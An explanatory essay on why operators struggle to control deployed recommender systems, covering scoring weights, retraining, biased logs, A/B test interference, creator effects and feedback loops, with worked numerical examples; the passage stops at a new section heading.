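# Why recommender systems are hard to control once they are deployed

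## How a recommender system works and what controlling it means

A recommender system consists of the software that selects and orders items for each user, plus the data and models that software relies on. Video apps, social networks, music services and online shops all use one because they have far too many items for people to browse. Instagram's Explore page, where people look for new content, draws on billions of posts and has hundreds of millions of visitors a day, according to its owner, Meta. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca write in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) that recommended items now make up most of what people consume on such platforms.

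The early systems, in the late 1990s, worked by resemblance: find people who liked the same films as Peter, and offer him whatever else they liked. Researchers judged the results partly by asking users whether they found the suggestions useful and trusted them. De Pasquale and colleagues place the change of emphasis in the years of the Netflix Prize (2006–2010), a public contest to predict the ratings that viewers would give to films. Many of the winning entries relied on a method that gives each user *u* a list of numbers *p*, gives each item *i* a list *q*, and scores the pair by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products:

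s(u, i) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ

One entry might end up measuring how comedic a film is in the film's list and how much the viewer likes comedy in the viewer's list. Nobody assigns these meanings; the system learns the lists from past ratings. Today's models are much larger, but the system still predicts what a user will do with each item and shows the items with the best predictions.

### One request through a video feed

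Suppose a user opens a short-video app in the morning. The night before, she watched three baking videos to the end, liked one of them, and skipped a football clip after two seconds. The app recorded all of this. The pipeline is the whole process that turns such records into what appears on her screen, through training, retrieval, ranking and filtering, and then records how she responds.

Before her visit, the operator trains the system on examples made from the logs of a great many users. Each example pairs a person and an item with what the person did. *DRanker* (2026) describes the model that orders titles on the Disney+ homepage, where a daily job samples from several months of viewing history and produces hundreds of millions of examples. Every example depends on exposure, meaning that the system showed the item to the user. If the system never showed her a video, her lack of response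 to it carries no information.

The system has to answer her request almost at once, and running the best model over the entire stock would take far too long. So the first stage, retrieval, cuts the stock to a few hundred or thousand candidates. It usually uses a "two-tower" model, a pair of neural networks. One turns the user and her recent history into a list of numbers, the other does the same for each video, and training brings the two lists closer together when the user engaged with the video. The operator can compute the video lists in advance, so at request time the system only has to compute her list and look up the nearest videos. But each network receives data about only the user or only the video, so the model cannot use facts about the two together, such as how often she has watched this particular creator. Meta describes such facts as usually the most powerful. Other sources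 add candidates too, such as trending posts or videos similar to those she has liked, and staff set how much each source contributes.

Ranking then takes two steps. On Explore, a light model narrows thousands of candidates to the best hundred. Meta trains it to predict which items a heavier model would rank highest, so its training target is another model's output rather than user behavior. The heavier model then ranks those hundred using all the available information, including facts about the pair of user and item.

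Recommender systems filter items at several points. X (2026) has published code and a description of its For You feed. One set of filters runs before scoring and removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked. A second set runs after selection and removes spam, violence and deleted posts. Between the two, the system lowers the scores of posts from authors who appear repeatedly. Some apps also reorder the items a final time on the phone, as in the video pipeline described in *Heterogeneous Multi-treatment Uplift Modeling for Trade-off Optimization in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025).

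Then the videos reach her screen. She watches one twice, skips the next and closes the app during the third. The system logs each of these reactions and soon uses it as a new training example.

Recommender systems are divided into stages to reduce computation, and the division may not last in this form. *UNIQUE* (2026) describes a feed system with a single design for both retrieval and ranking, though its live use since January 2026 has been in the retrieval stage.

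### How several predictions become one score

The late-stage ranker makes several predictions for each video. X's model estimates the probability of fifteen actions, among them a like, a reply and a repost, but also a block, a mute and a report. To put the items in order the system needs a single number, and the common way to get one is a weighted sum. Staff choose the weights. For a video feed the sum might look like this:

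Score = (weight × chance of a like) + (weight × chance of a comment) + (weight × expected minutes watched) − (weight × chance of a "see less")

Here is the sum for two videos competing for the same place. All the numbers are invented.

| Term | Weight | Baking lesson: prediction | Points | Filmed quarrel: prediction | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Comment | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
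| Minutes watched | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| "See less" | −10 | 0.002 | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| **Score** | | | **0.36** | | **0.30** |

The baking lesson ranks first. Suppose the staff want more conversation and raise the weight on comments from 4 to 8. The lesson then scores 0.40 and the quarrel 0.50, so the quarrel ranks first. The order flips once the weight passes 5.5. The predictions have not changed, so the model is as accurate as before.

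Real weights can be far more lopsided. X released its own in August 2026, and Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 5 for a reply, against −43 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. The negative weights are so large because they multiply very small probabilities. Even so, a predicted 1-in-468 chance of a report is enough to cancel a certain like. Platforms also adjust their weights frequently, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*. Mick, a user who reads each release of X's code, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −47.52 in late September and −55.72 in the latest release covered. This reading is unofficial, but anyone can check it against the code.

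Some operators have begun to replace the hand-made sum with a model that learns how to combine the predictions. In *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation*, He, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe one such model at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with hundreds of millions of daily users. They acknowledge that hand-made formulas need few resources and are flexible and easy to interpret, but say they personalise poorly. They report that the model increased time spent in the app by 1.39%. The engineers still had to decide what the model should count as success. They chose a rule of thumb that ranks items with several positive reactions above items with one, and those above items with none.

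### Retraining and implicit feedback

A deployed recommender usually keeps changing. Disney+ retrains its ranker frequently during the week, and Meta retrains the Explore rankers as often as every hour. Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025) reports that the delay before an update reaches users has also fallen. It was three to six hours in 2021–22, then 10 to 30 minutes, and is now about one minute for the fastest updates. Different parts of a model change at different rates, so the version in use is often a mixture of old and new parts. Meta found that this does not harm predictions for many of its recommendation models.

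Updating a model faster leaves less time to check it. Meta lets the teams that own its models choose how thoroughly to check an update before releasing it. The cautious route validates the update for tens of minutes, then tries it on 10% of the machines for another 15 minutes before sending it to the rest. The fastest route runs only basic sanity checks and sends the update out in real time, so the version in use has not been tested beyond those checks. Teams on this route rely on detecting failures quickly and rolling the update back. Meta acknowledges that this approach assumes failures are rare and that the benefit of a fresher model outweighs the harm they do.

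This retraining mostly uses implicit feedback, which is behaviour from which the operator infers a preference the user never expressed. Implicit feedback is much more plentiful than explicit feedback because every video shown yields a watch time, even if it is only one second, while most viewers of most videos press nothing. *UniRec* (2026), another paper on Kuaishou's ranking, uses logs in which the rate of the predicted reactions ranges from 0.2% to 38.2%. At 0.2%, the system has to show an average of 500 videos to collect one positive example.

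Researchers draw the line between explicit and implicit signals in different places. He and colleagues count likes and shares as explicit, while De Pasquale and colleagues count only ratings. Under either definition, the signals need interpretation, and the right interpretation varies from person to person. He and colleagues found that new users follow creators at more than twice the rate of the most active users (after normalisation), and that people tend to show approval of film and television clips by watching longer, but of music by liking, following and saving. The same reaction is therefore stronger evidence in some cases than in others.

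### What it means to control such a system

The operators of a recommender system control it if they can state what behaviour they want, see whether it occurs, and change the system's behaviour without causing other unwanted behaviour. If they cannot do one of these things, the system is out of control to that extent, even if it runs smoothly and makes money.

Suppose an operator decides that users should not get long unbroken runs of videos about extreme dieting. Somebody has to define how long a run is too long and what makes a diet extreme, in terms that software can apply to millions of new videos. The ranking score can't enforce the rule, because it belongs to one video and a run is a property of several. X's ranker, for instance, is designed to score each post without reference to the others in its batch, which keeps the scores consistent and reusable. Rules about sequences have to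 be applied after scoring. Meta gives the example of a rule against consecutive items from the same author. That rule is easy to write because the system records who the author is, whereas it has no such record of whether a diet is extreme.

If the operator manages to write the rule, it must then check whether the runs have stopped for particular people, not just on average. Operators have struggled with much simpler questions. Meta says that Instagram, which has more than 1,000 models, had no consistent definition of prediction quality and that problems "went unnoticed". Meta has since built a measure that compares predictions with what users did. This would expose a model that overestimates likes, but not one that keeps correctly predicting that a certain user will watch one more dieting video. Outsiders have even less information. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called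 an earlier release of X's code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X has since published its weights, which is an improvement, but they do not show what any person received.

Controlling a recommender also means changing its behaviour, and operators have many settings they can adjust. Meta says Explore has "literally hundreds of tunable parameters". Its engineers can give software a goal and limits on how far other measures may fall, then have it search for good settings on live traffic, which sometimes takes more than a month. Changing settings by hand is quicker, but the effect is harder to judge. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the reply prediction had been the largest source of posts designed to enrage people, because users who replied angrily were shown more of them. The team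 therefore multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, and Bier claims that posts designed to enrage people became far rarer. The reporter who quotes him in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* says his own feed suggests otherwise, and neither account is enough to establish whether the change worked.

Engineers have a stricter notion of control, which De Pasquale and colleagues apply to recommenders. They describe the user by a state *x* (her interests and opinions, say) that changes over time according to

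xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, yₜ)

where *y* is what the system shows her at time *t*. Similar equations describe the creators and the recommender itself, and the outputs of each enter the equations of the others. Choosing *y* so that the whole arrangement goes where one wants is then a control problem, of the same family as steering an aircraft. They add that designers have not traditionally treated recommendation this way.

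Controlling a recommender system is different from making it accurate. An accurate system correctly predicts how users will react, but the same predictions can support opposite choices, as the two videos in the table showed. De Pasquale and colleagues argue that even a perfect predictor would leave open how to divide attention among items, because a tiny difference in score can decide which item gets the top of the list and most of the views. Researchers who studied X's feed report that the better the system read users' behaviour, the further the feed moved from the values users had stated, according to *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees with You* from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

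Security, which keeps intruders out of machines and accounts, is also separate from control. A click farm, where people or bots simulate interest in a video for pay, can change the video's ranking without breaking into anything, by using the same buttons as everyone else.

Controlling a recommender system involves more than enforcing the platform's published content rules. Those rules determine which items may appear at all, and a filter can apply them to each item separately. They don't cover the sequence of items the system recommends, so it could show someone twenty dieting videos in a row without breaking any rule.

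### The argument in outline

Operators test their systems, often with great care, but they mostly test individual parts, such as a retrieval model, a ranker or a new filter. The argument that such testing is not enough has five premises.

1. Tests use data that differ from the data a system meets in deployment.
2. What a system shows to people alters the data that it later receives.
3. Some of those data come from people with aims of their own, who want the system to favour their material.
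4. Parts that are sound when taken singly need not make a sound whole.
5. Failures are hard to see, and the available corrections are weak.

Conclusion: testing each component does not secure control of the system.

This is a modest conclusion, since it allows that component tests are worth running and that somebody might gain control by other means. The premise about parts and wholes, that good components don't guarantee a good system, would be enough to establish it. If the premises about data also hold, a test can mislead even about the one component it examines. Much also depends on whether failures really are hard to see and correct. An operator that could spot bad behaviour within the hour and reverse it cleanly could tolerate misleading tests, skewed data and some hostile users, because it could repair the damage as it came.

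## Why good test results do not predict behaviour in use

Operators usually test a new version of a recommender in two ways before releasing it to everyone. In offline evaluation, engineers run the new version on records of past behaviour without showing its choices to anyone. This takes little time or money, so they can discard weak ideas early. Versions that do well go on to an A/B test, where randomly chosen users get the new version and the operator compares them with the rest. Both tests measure the new version under conditions that its release will change.

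### Distribution shift

In each training example, call the facts about the user and the video the input *x*, and what the user did the outcome *y*. The distribution of these examples is how often each combination occurs, and it has two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data the model receives in use. The shift can be in P(x), which is how often an input occurs, in P(y | x), which is how likely each outcome is once the input is known, or in both.

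When only the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, the change is called covariate shift. For example, many more teenagers open the app at noon during school holidays, but their tastes stay the same. A model that learned those tastes well will still perform well, but one trained on data from few teenagers may not, and its average accuracy on term-time data will hide the weakness.

Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the probability of an outcome given the inputs. For example, people play a Christmas song to the end in December, but the same people skip it in January. More December data won't help predict the January skips, because it records outcomes that no longer hold.

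The world causes both of these shifts, but the recommender causes shifts too. Suppose an operator doubles the weight on comments, so that the filmed quarrel from the earlier table outranks the baking lesson. The users, their tastes and the videos stay the same, but different pairs of user and video reach the screen, so the mix of inputs changes. If the new feed gradually alters what people like, P(y | x) will change too.

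Frequent retraining helps mainly with changes in the world. Meta's hourly updates on Explore can pick up a holiday or a new fashion fairly soon, but they can't prepare a model for the shift that an unreleased version will cause, because the data doesn't exist yet. Retraining on data that the system itself selected also creates other problems.

### What the logs leave out

Offline tests rely on logs, which contain reactions only to what an older version of the system showed. De Pasquale and colleagues list several resulting biases. Users choose which items to react to, so their recorded reactions are not a fair sample of their opinions (selection bias). A missing reaction may mean that the user wasn't interested, or that the system never showed her the item (exposure bias). Items near the top of a list get more attention regardless of merit (position bias). People also imitate one another,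 so a like may reflect the likes already there (conformity bias).

Position bias can make a worse video look better when videos are compared by clicks. Suppose everyone looks at the first place in a list, but only 40% of people look at the fifth. If 10% of the people who see the first video click it, it gets 10 clicks per 100 visits. A better video in fifth place, clicked by 20% of the people who see it, gets only 8. An operator that knows how often people look at each place can correct for this by dividing each video's clicks by the number of people who looked at it. For the fifth video, that is 8 out of 40, or 20%.

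Exposure bias is harder to undo. Suppose a new ranker would show our baking enthusiast a long documentary about bread. The old ranker never showed it to her, so the log has no record of her reaction to it. Engineers can leave the documentary out of the calculation or count it as a failure, but they still won't know whether she would have watched it. The log is therefore least informative about the recommendations that differ from the old ranker's, which were the reason for building the new one.

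### Correcting the logs by weighting

The standard correction is inverse-propensity estimation. A propensity is the probability that the old system would show a given item to a given user. If the operator recorded these probabilities, it can estimate how much reward (clicks, say) a new system would have earned by averaging over the *n* events in the log:

Estimate = (1/n) × Σ reward × (new probability of showing the item / old probability of showing the item)

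The formula gives more weight to items that the old system showed less often than the new system would. An item enters the log in proportion to its old probability, and each appearance counts for the new probability divided by the old. The old probability therefore cancels, and on average the item contributes in proportion to its new probability. The method thus corrects for shift in the inputs, and it assumes that people would react to an item as they did before.

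Statisticians used such weights in surveys and medical studies long before anyone applied them to recommenders. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) is often cited for the method, but it credits this older work and earlier research on choosing advertisements and news. Its contribution was to apply the method to tables of ratings, where most entries are missing. The paper compares recommending a film with giving a patient a drug. In both cases, researchers see what happened to the people who got the recommendation or the drug and want to know what would have happened to the others.

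In one experiment, researchers took a complete set of film ratings and revealed about 5% of them, in proportions that mimicked the ratings real users give. They then scored several sets of predictions. One set wrongly gave five stars to a number of one-star films. Another made the smaller mistake of giving five stars to the same number of four-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, but an uncorrected test on the revealed ratings estimated them at 0.011 and 0.173, so it ranked the worse predictions higher. This happened because people seldom rate films they hate, so the revealed data contained few of the one-star films on which the worse predictions failed. When the researchers weighted each revealed rating by the inverse of its probability of being revealed, the estimates averaged 0.102 and 0.026, matching the true errors. This was a favourable case, though, because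 the researchers had set the probabilities themselves and knew them exactly.

The correction makes the estimate noisier. If the old system showed a video in 1% of events and the new one would always show it, each logged showing gets a weight of 1/0.01 = 100. In a log of 1,000 events, a single click on that video then moves the estimate by 100/1,000 = 0.1, or ten percentage points.

Suppose a video's true click rate is 5% and the old system has shown it about ten times. There is about a 61% chance that the log contains no clicks, which gives an estimate of 0. There is a 30% chance of one click, which gives an estimate of 10%, and a 9% chance of two or more, which gives 20% or higher. Averaged over many such logs, the estimate is the correct 5%, but no single log of this size can produce that figure. A larger log would help, but it would still have the least data on the new system's most unusual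 choices.

Schnabel and colleagues also tried dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of entries. This introduces a small bias but often reduces noise. It reduced noise in their measure of rating errors but not in their measure of ranking quality.

Weighting an old recommender's logs to estimate how a new one would perform works only if the old one had some chance, however small, of showing any item to any user. A ranker that always shows its highest-scoring videos doesn't meet this condition, so an operator who wants usable logs has to add some random choices, which will give a few users worse videos. Evaluating whole screens is even harder. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to fill ten places in order from a hundred candidates, so almost any particular screen will be missing from the log.

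### How well offline results hold up

Offline tests still have some value. Krauth's Berkeley thesis, *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems* (2022), describes a test of eleven recommenders in six simulated worlds. Krauth and co-authors scored each recommender offline, then let it recommend items, collect ratings and retrain. In all six worlds, the offline scores predicted the average rating that simulated users later gave to the items they were shown. In a separate experiment, the researchers skewed the offline data towards high or low ratings. The skew sometimes made every recommender look better than it was, but it hardly changed their order.

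This result supports using offline tests to weed out poor candidates, as Krauth recommends, but it may not hold for a large platform. The team drew its offline data at random to remove the bias that an older recommender would have left in them. The eleven candidates also ranged from random guessing to a perfect knowledge of users' tastes, and it is easier to rank such different candidates than to choose between two good ones. Krauth found that beyond a certain point, better offline scores brought little improvement in ratings.

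In simulations, a neural network called AutoRec barely beat random guessing on its first recommendations, but it quickly matched the best systems once it could learn from reactions to its own choices. More data alone did not explain the improvement, because AutoRec did significantly worse when researchers trained it on the same total number of ratings drawn at random. An operator who tested it offline on a fixed set of records would have rejected it.

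### A/B tests when both versions learn from the same data

An A/B test avoids the problem of missing reactions, because real users respond to what the new version shows them. Random assignment also means that the two groups should differ only by chance before the test begins. The operator wants to know how the platform would do if everyone had the new version, compared with how it would do if everyone had the old one. But the test measures the difference between two groups while both versions run side by side. The two quantities are equal if each person's behaviour depends only on the version that person got. They can differ if one group's treatment affects the other group, which statisticians call interference.

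Recommenders are prone to interference because they learn during the test. Operators commonly pool all users' reactions and train the models for both versions on them. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) gives the example of a video app that ranks videos by a weighted sum of two predictions: whether the user will finish a video and how long she will spend on it. The operator tests a version that puts more weight on time spent. That version shows more long videos, so the pool contains more reactions to long videos, which changes the models' predictions for both groups. The comparison group then no longer gets the feed it would have had without the test.

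Si simulated such a test with 1.28 million users, half of them on each version, and repeated it 100 times. The table gives the results for one measure, the share of videos shown that were short. The final column comes from runs in which the two versions were identical, so any "significant" difference was a false alarm. A sound test would give a false alarm about 5% of the time.

| How the models train during the test | Average error (percentage points) | Spread between repeated tests (percentage points) | False alarms with identical versions |
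|---|---|---|---|
| On one shared pool | +1.8 | 0.2 | 4% |
| Not at all | +1.1 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Each on its own group's data | −0.3 | 1.5 | 94% |
| On the pool, with Si's weights | +0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |

When the two versions share a pool of data, the test's average error is many times larger than the variation between repeated tests, so repeating the test would give a similar wrong result. A trial run with identical versions would not reveal the problem either, because sharing a pool does not bias the result when both versions produce the same kind of data.

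Training the two models on separate data removes most of the error, but each model then learns from half as many examples, and the two differ by chance. The usual formula for statistical significance ignores this variation, which causes the false alarms. Si's remedy uses all the data. An extra model estimates how likely each record was to come from one version or the other, and each version's model gives more weight to the records its own version would tend to produce. This cuts the error to a ninth of what it is with the shared pool. But it still gives false alarms in 45% of runs on this measure and about 10% on the other two, so an operator would need a better way to calculate significance before relying on it.

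*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a paper mostly by Google researchers, calls this kind of interference "symbiosis bias". In its simulation, 100 users chose among 1,000 items that appeared gradually, while pairs of recommenders competed. In the worst cases, the ordinary A/B test overstated how often users took up a recommender's suggestions by nearly a factor of ten. This often happened because one recommender tried unfamiliar items and the other learned from the results.

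Brennan and colleagues also looked for bias caused by data leaking between test groups in a real system with millions of users. The test covered 25% of traffic and assigned whole countries to either the old version or a new one that promoted recently published content. People in countries that kept the old version also began to watch more recent content, and the increase was larger where their viewing habits overlapped more with those of countries that got the new version. This is what one would expect if data were leaking between the groups. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that comparing before-and-after differences between countries isn't fully rigorous. Countries with similar habits may also respond to the same events, which could produce the same pattern.

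Assigning each country, or other cluster of similar users, to a single version also reduces the bias, because people then learn mostly from others in their own group. In the simulation, this reduced the bias less than separating the data did and gave less precise results, but it didn't add a new bias by leaving the models with too few examples. Switching everyone back and forth between versions prevents mixing at any one time, but a user may see a product under one version and buy it under the other.

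An error in the size of an effect may not matter much if the operator only needs to know which version is better. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) work out when a test on pooled data correctly identifies the better version. They treat a recommender as a procedure that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. It can exploit the option that has done best so far or explore others to learn about them. Exploring gives up some reward now to make better choices later.

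A recommender that only exploits, meaning it shows users whatever already looks best in its data, may on its own settle early on mediocre videos and never discover better ones. In a test against a recommender that explores, it gets the other's discoveries through the shared data without showing users the bad videos tried along the way, so it wins. When the operator then releases it to everyone, no exploring recommender is left to discover better videos.

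Li and colleagues prove that, in their model, the test favours the worse recommender when that recommender is worse because it explores too little. The true gap between the two recommenders grows in proportion to the number of recommendations, while the measured gap favours the worse one and grows only with the logarithm of that number. If the worse recommender is worse because it explores too much, the test still favours the better one. These theorems concern a simplified model and don't show how often real tests go wrong in this way. But too little exploration is a plausible condition in practice, since a ranker trained on engagement exploits known preferences by default.

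Operators usually release a new version to more and more users in stages, which gives them a way to check the test result. If overall performance falls as the version that won the test gets more traffic, the test result is probably wrong.

Interference won't be large in every test. In the field experiment described in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), the operator treated 10% of users and changed only about 0.25% of their daily recommendations. The platform also updated its models in batches, which delayed any effect on other users. The paper still treats its estimates as lower bounds, because any effect that spread through the shared models would have made treated and untreated users more alike.

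### When creators serve both groups

The two groups in a test can affect each other through competition as well as through shared data. Suppose an operator boosts a random 5% of new creators to test whether a boost helps them. The boosted creators gain views, partly from the creators who got no boost. If the operator then boosts all new creators, they compete with one another for the same viewers, and much of the gain disappears.

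*The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), based on work done at Snap, describes the usual remedy. The operator divides creators and viewers into groups, and viewers see only creators in their own group. Google and LinkedIn use versions of this design. The bias it removes can be very large. The paper cites earlier work on competition for shared budgets in which interference reached 230% of the effect under study.

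Isolating a group of viewers and creators for an experiment changes what the viewers see, even when the recommender is unchanged. Shen and colleagues ran the same recommender for everyone and varied only the share of creators available. With 10% of viewers in the group, reducing the share of creators from 70% to 10% cut viewing of new, unfamiliar content by 12.3% and completed stories by 19.0%. In a smaller group, with 2% of viewers and creators, viewing time for such content fell by 29.8%. The effect on the feed as a whole was about a tenth as large, but experiments on creators are mostly about new content, so isolation distorts the very results the operator wants to measure.

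One would expect the loss to vanish on a big platform, since a tenth of a vast catalogue is still vast. Shen and colleagues show that it depends on how match quality is distributed. They suppose that a viewer's enjoyment depends on the best match among the *n* available items, and define the loss from keeping a fraction *p* of them as

L(p) = 1 − (expected best match among pn items) / (expected best match among n items)

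If there is a ceiling on how good a match can be, a large platform has plenty of items near the ceiling and the loss shrinks to nothing. If a few rare matches are far better than all the others, the formula becomes, for large *n*,

L(p) = 1 − p^(1/α)

where a smaller α means that the best matches stand out more. The size of the platform has dropped out. With α = 20, to pick a round number, keeping a tenth of the creators costs about 11% on a platform of any size. The data from Snap are consistent with this pattern, although the researchers present thinning as one important contributor to the loss and not the only possible one.

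Both groups suffer from the smaller catalogue, so the comparison between them may still be fair, but users will have a better selection after release than either group had in the test. Shen and colleagues advise operators to estimate the loss in advance, make the groups large enough to keep it tolerable, and use another design if they can't.

### Effects that appear after the test ends

Some consequences of a release need more time, or more users, than a test provides. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe this from their work at Roblox, a games platform. If a new version reaches a share ρ of users, they define its bias as

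Bias(ρ) = effect measured in the test − effect of a full release

When ρ, the share of users who get the new version, is small, the old version still shapes nearly everything around the new one. Creators have no reason to change their work for a ranker that few people use. An item that becomes popular only when many people see it at once won't reach enough people in the test. A multiplayer game may have too few players in the test group to be fun. Zheng and Zhao conclude that tests usually favour the existing version.

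Zheng and Zhao describe two cases in which changes did better after release than in tests. In the first, Roblox redesigned the thumbnail images in its recommendations and released the change in two phases. The test before each phase found no significant effect, but analyses after release found an improvement both times. They suggest that creators had meanwhile adapted their images to the new format. The second case involved changes to the ranking formula. Zheng and Zhao do not report how large these differences were or how they measured the later effects. This is a serious gap because once everyone has a new version, there may be no comparable group left on the old one, and other things could have caused the improvement.

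A test on a small share of users can miss harm that appears after a full release. Suppose an operator doubles the weight its recommender gives to comments and tests the change for two weeks on 5% of users. Filmed quarrels get somewhat more views, but few creators notice. After a full release creators do notice, and some start filming quarrels. The test measured how users respond to the existing supply of quarrels, not to the larger supply that follows the release.

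Zheng and Zhao recommend a stage at which half of users have each version, to see whether the measured effect grows with the share of users on the new version. This is sensible and combines well with the check that Li and colleagues propose. It is less useful for detecting slow effects, because creators may take months to change what they make, and half of users may still have the old version when the operator decides.

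### What successful A/B tests establish

Large platforms run thousands of A/B tests, and the changes they adopt as a result seem to work, so the method may be more reliable than the preceding argument suggests. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) reports a typical success. An operator compared three variants of a new ranking method with its existing model on a large short-video platform, giving each an equal share of traffic. All three increased engagement, and the variant that combined the other two did best on active days, watch time and skips.

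Because the operator assigned users at random, a result like this can't easily be explained by keener users in one group. It also shows that the new models worked on live traffic, with real delays and data, which no offline test can show. If one of them had failed badly, most users would never have seen it. And when a change is small and the versions explore about as much as each other, there is good reason to think the test at least identified the better one.

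A large number of successful tests is weaker evidence than it seems. A test succeeds when the new version beats the old one on the test's own measurement. If that measurement is biased, repeating the test won't reveal the bias, just as repeating Si's simulated test with pooled data would only have confirmed the error. To check the method, an operator has to compare its tests' predictions with what happened after release, as Zheng and Zhao tried to do. Brennan and colleagues' evidence of leakage between countries is another reason to do this.

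Even an unbiased test measures only the average effect of one change on whatever the operator chose to measure, over the weeks the test lasted. The average can rise while a small number of users start to receive the long runs of dieting videos that the operator wanted to prevent. The test also does not show how the change will interact with others that the platform adopts in the same month.

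## Feedback loops: training on data the system selected

The operator trains the next version of the recommender on people's reactions to what the current version shows them. Gaps in the logs therefore affect later versions as well as individual tests. If the current version never shows a video, the next version has no reactions to that video to learn from, so it is unlikely to show it either. This cycle, in which a system's outputs affect the data it later learns from, is called a feedback loop.

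To isolate the effect of such a loop, suppose that people's tastes never change. If what they watch still changes while the rest of the app stays the same, it must be because the system is showing them different things.

### Five kinds of loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts loops by what the system's decision affects. The examples here are for a video app.

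| Loop | What a recommendation affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the app | People who get a poor feed leave, so later data come mostly from people who get a good one |
| Individual | The user's tastes | A month of baking videos makes her keener on baking |
| Feature | The recorded facts about her that the model uses as inputs | Her profile lists many hours of baking, partly because the app kept offering it |
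| Model | Which examples the model trains on | The app never shows her a documentary about bread, so it gets no example of her reaction |
| Outcome | The reaction itself | She clicks a video because it is at the top, though she is no more interested in it than before |

Holding people's tastes constant removes the individual loop but leaves the other four, and several loops can run at once. The 2025 literature review *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* focuses on the model loop, which nearly every recommender has.

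Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop with 1,000 users and a single video. Each user has an interest in the video between 0 and 1. The system predicts from each user's past clicks how likely they are to click, recommends the video if the chance is above 50%, and retrains on the result. In most runs, the users form two groups, with average interests of 0.7 and 0.3.

In a simulation of the sampling loop, users left if they did not get the recommendation, and each newcomer was more likely to come from whichever group was already larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps and then stayed at about that size. Real apps probably lose people in this way too, but the simulation exaggerates the effect because its app has only one video and nothing else to offer people who dislike it.

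In the outcome loop, a recommendation raised the chance of a click by 20%, and the lack of one lowered it by the same amount. The model learned to predict these altered clicks, so its predictions settled about 0.2 above the keener group's true interest and about 0.2 below the other group's. More retraining would not have helped, because the model was already predicting clicks correctly and the system could not observe interest.

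### How an unlucky start becomes permanent

The model loop can do damage even when the system starts with fair data. Suppose an app has two new videos, a bread lesson and a cake lesson, and 10% of viewers would click on each. The app shows each video to 100 people. By luck, the bread lesson gets 12 clicks and the cake lesson gets 8. A gap at least this large would occur in about 40% of such trials.

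From then on, the app shows only the video with the higher estimated click rate. After 10,000 more showings, the bread lesson has about 1,012 clicks from 10,100 showings, so its estimate has fallen from 12% to the correct 10%. The cake lesson still has 8 clicks from 100 showings, so its estimate remains 8% and the app keeps showing the bread lesson. Retraining every hour would not change the cake lesson's estimate, because all the new data come from showings of the bread lesson.

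The app corrects its overestimates, because it keeps showing those videos and collecting data on them, but its underestimates persist because it stops showing the videos. It will show the cake lesson again only if a long enough run of bad luck pushes the bread lesson's estimate below 8%, and the chance of that ever happening is about one in eight.

Viewers lose nothing in this case because the two lessons are equally good, but the person who made the cake lesson loses the whole audience. De Pasquale and colleagues describe this kind of pattern as a rich-get-richer effect, which makes it harder for new creators to gain attention. If 12% of viewers would have clicked on the cake lesson, the viewers and the operator would lose as well, and no one could tell this from the app's records.

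Real systems are better able to correct this error because their models also learn from similar items. Clicks on other cake videos would raise the estimate for this one. The error is more likely to last when a whole group of items has little data, such as a new genre or videos in a less common language.

### Random exploration and its cost

The usual remedy is to make the app explore. Suppose it reserves 5% of the next 100,000 showings for the cake lesson. That is 5,000 showings, which should bring about 500 clicks. Added to the original 8 clicks from 100 showings, they give an estimate of

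508 / 5,100 = 9.96%

Chance would typically move this figure by about 0.4 percentage points in either direction, so the app now has a good estimate.

By exploring, the operator risks a small loss of clicks for a chance at a larger gain that it can repeat. The result depends on the cake lesson's true click rate, which the operator can't know in advance. If the rate is 10%, like the bread lesson's, exploring loses no clicks. If it is 8%, the 5,000 showings bring 400 clicks where the bread lesson would have brought 500, so the app loses 100 clicks out of about 10,000, or 1%. If it is 12%, the app gains 100 clicks. It can then also give the cake lesson 95% of the next 100,000 showings, for 1,900 more clicks than it would get from showing only bread.

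Testing every video is harder with a large catalogue. At a click rate of around 10%, an app needs about 900 showings to estimate one video's rate to within roughly a percentage point. A million new videos would take 900 million showings, and many of those would give people videos they don't want. Users who get too many of these may leave, which would start a sampling loop. An operator can reduce the number of showings by dropping videos that do very badly early on, and by using similar videos to make a first estimate.

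Exploration also supplies the random choices an operator needs to weight its logs, but it does not make the app divide showings more evenly. After the 5,000 showings, the estimates are about 10.00% for bread and 9.96% for cake. If the app gives all its remaining showings to the lesson with the higher estimate, bread will still get nearly all showings overall. For a more even split, the operator would need a different rule, such as dividing showings in proportion to the estimates.

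### An early simulation of a whole platform

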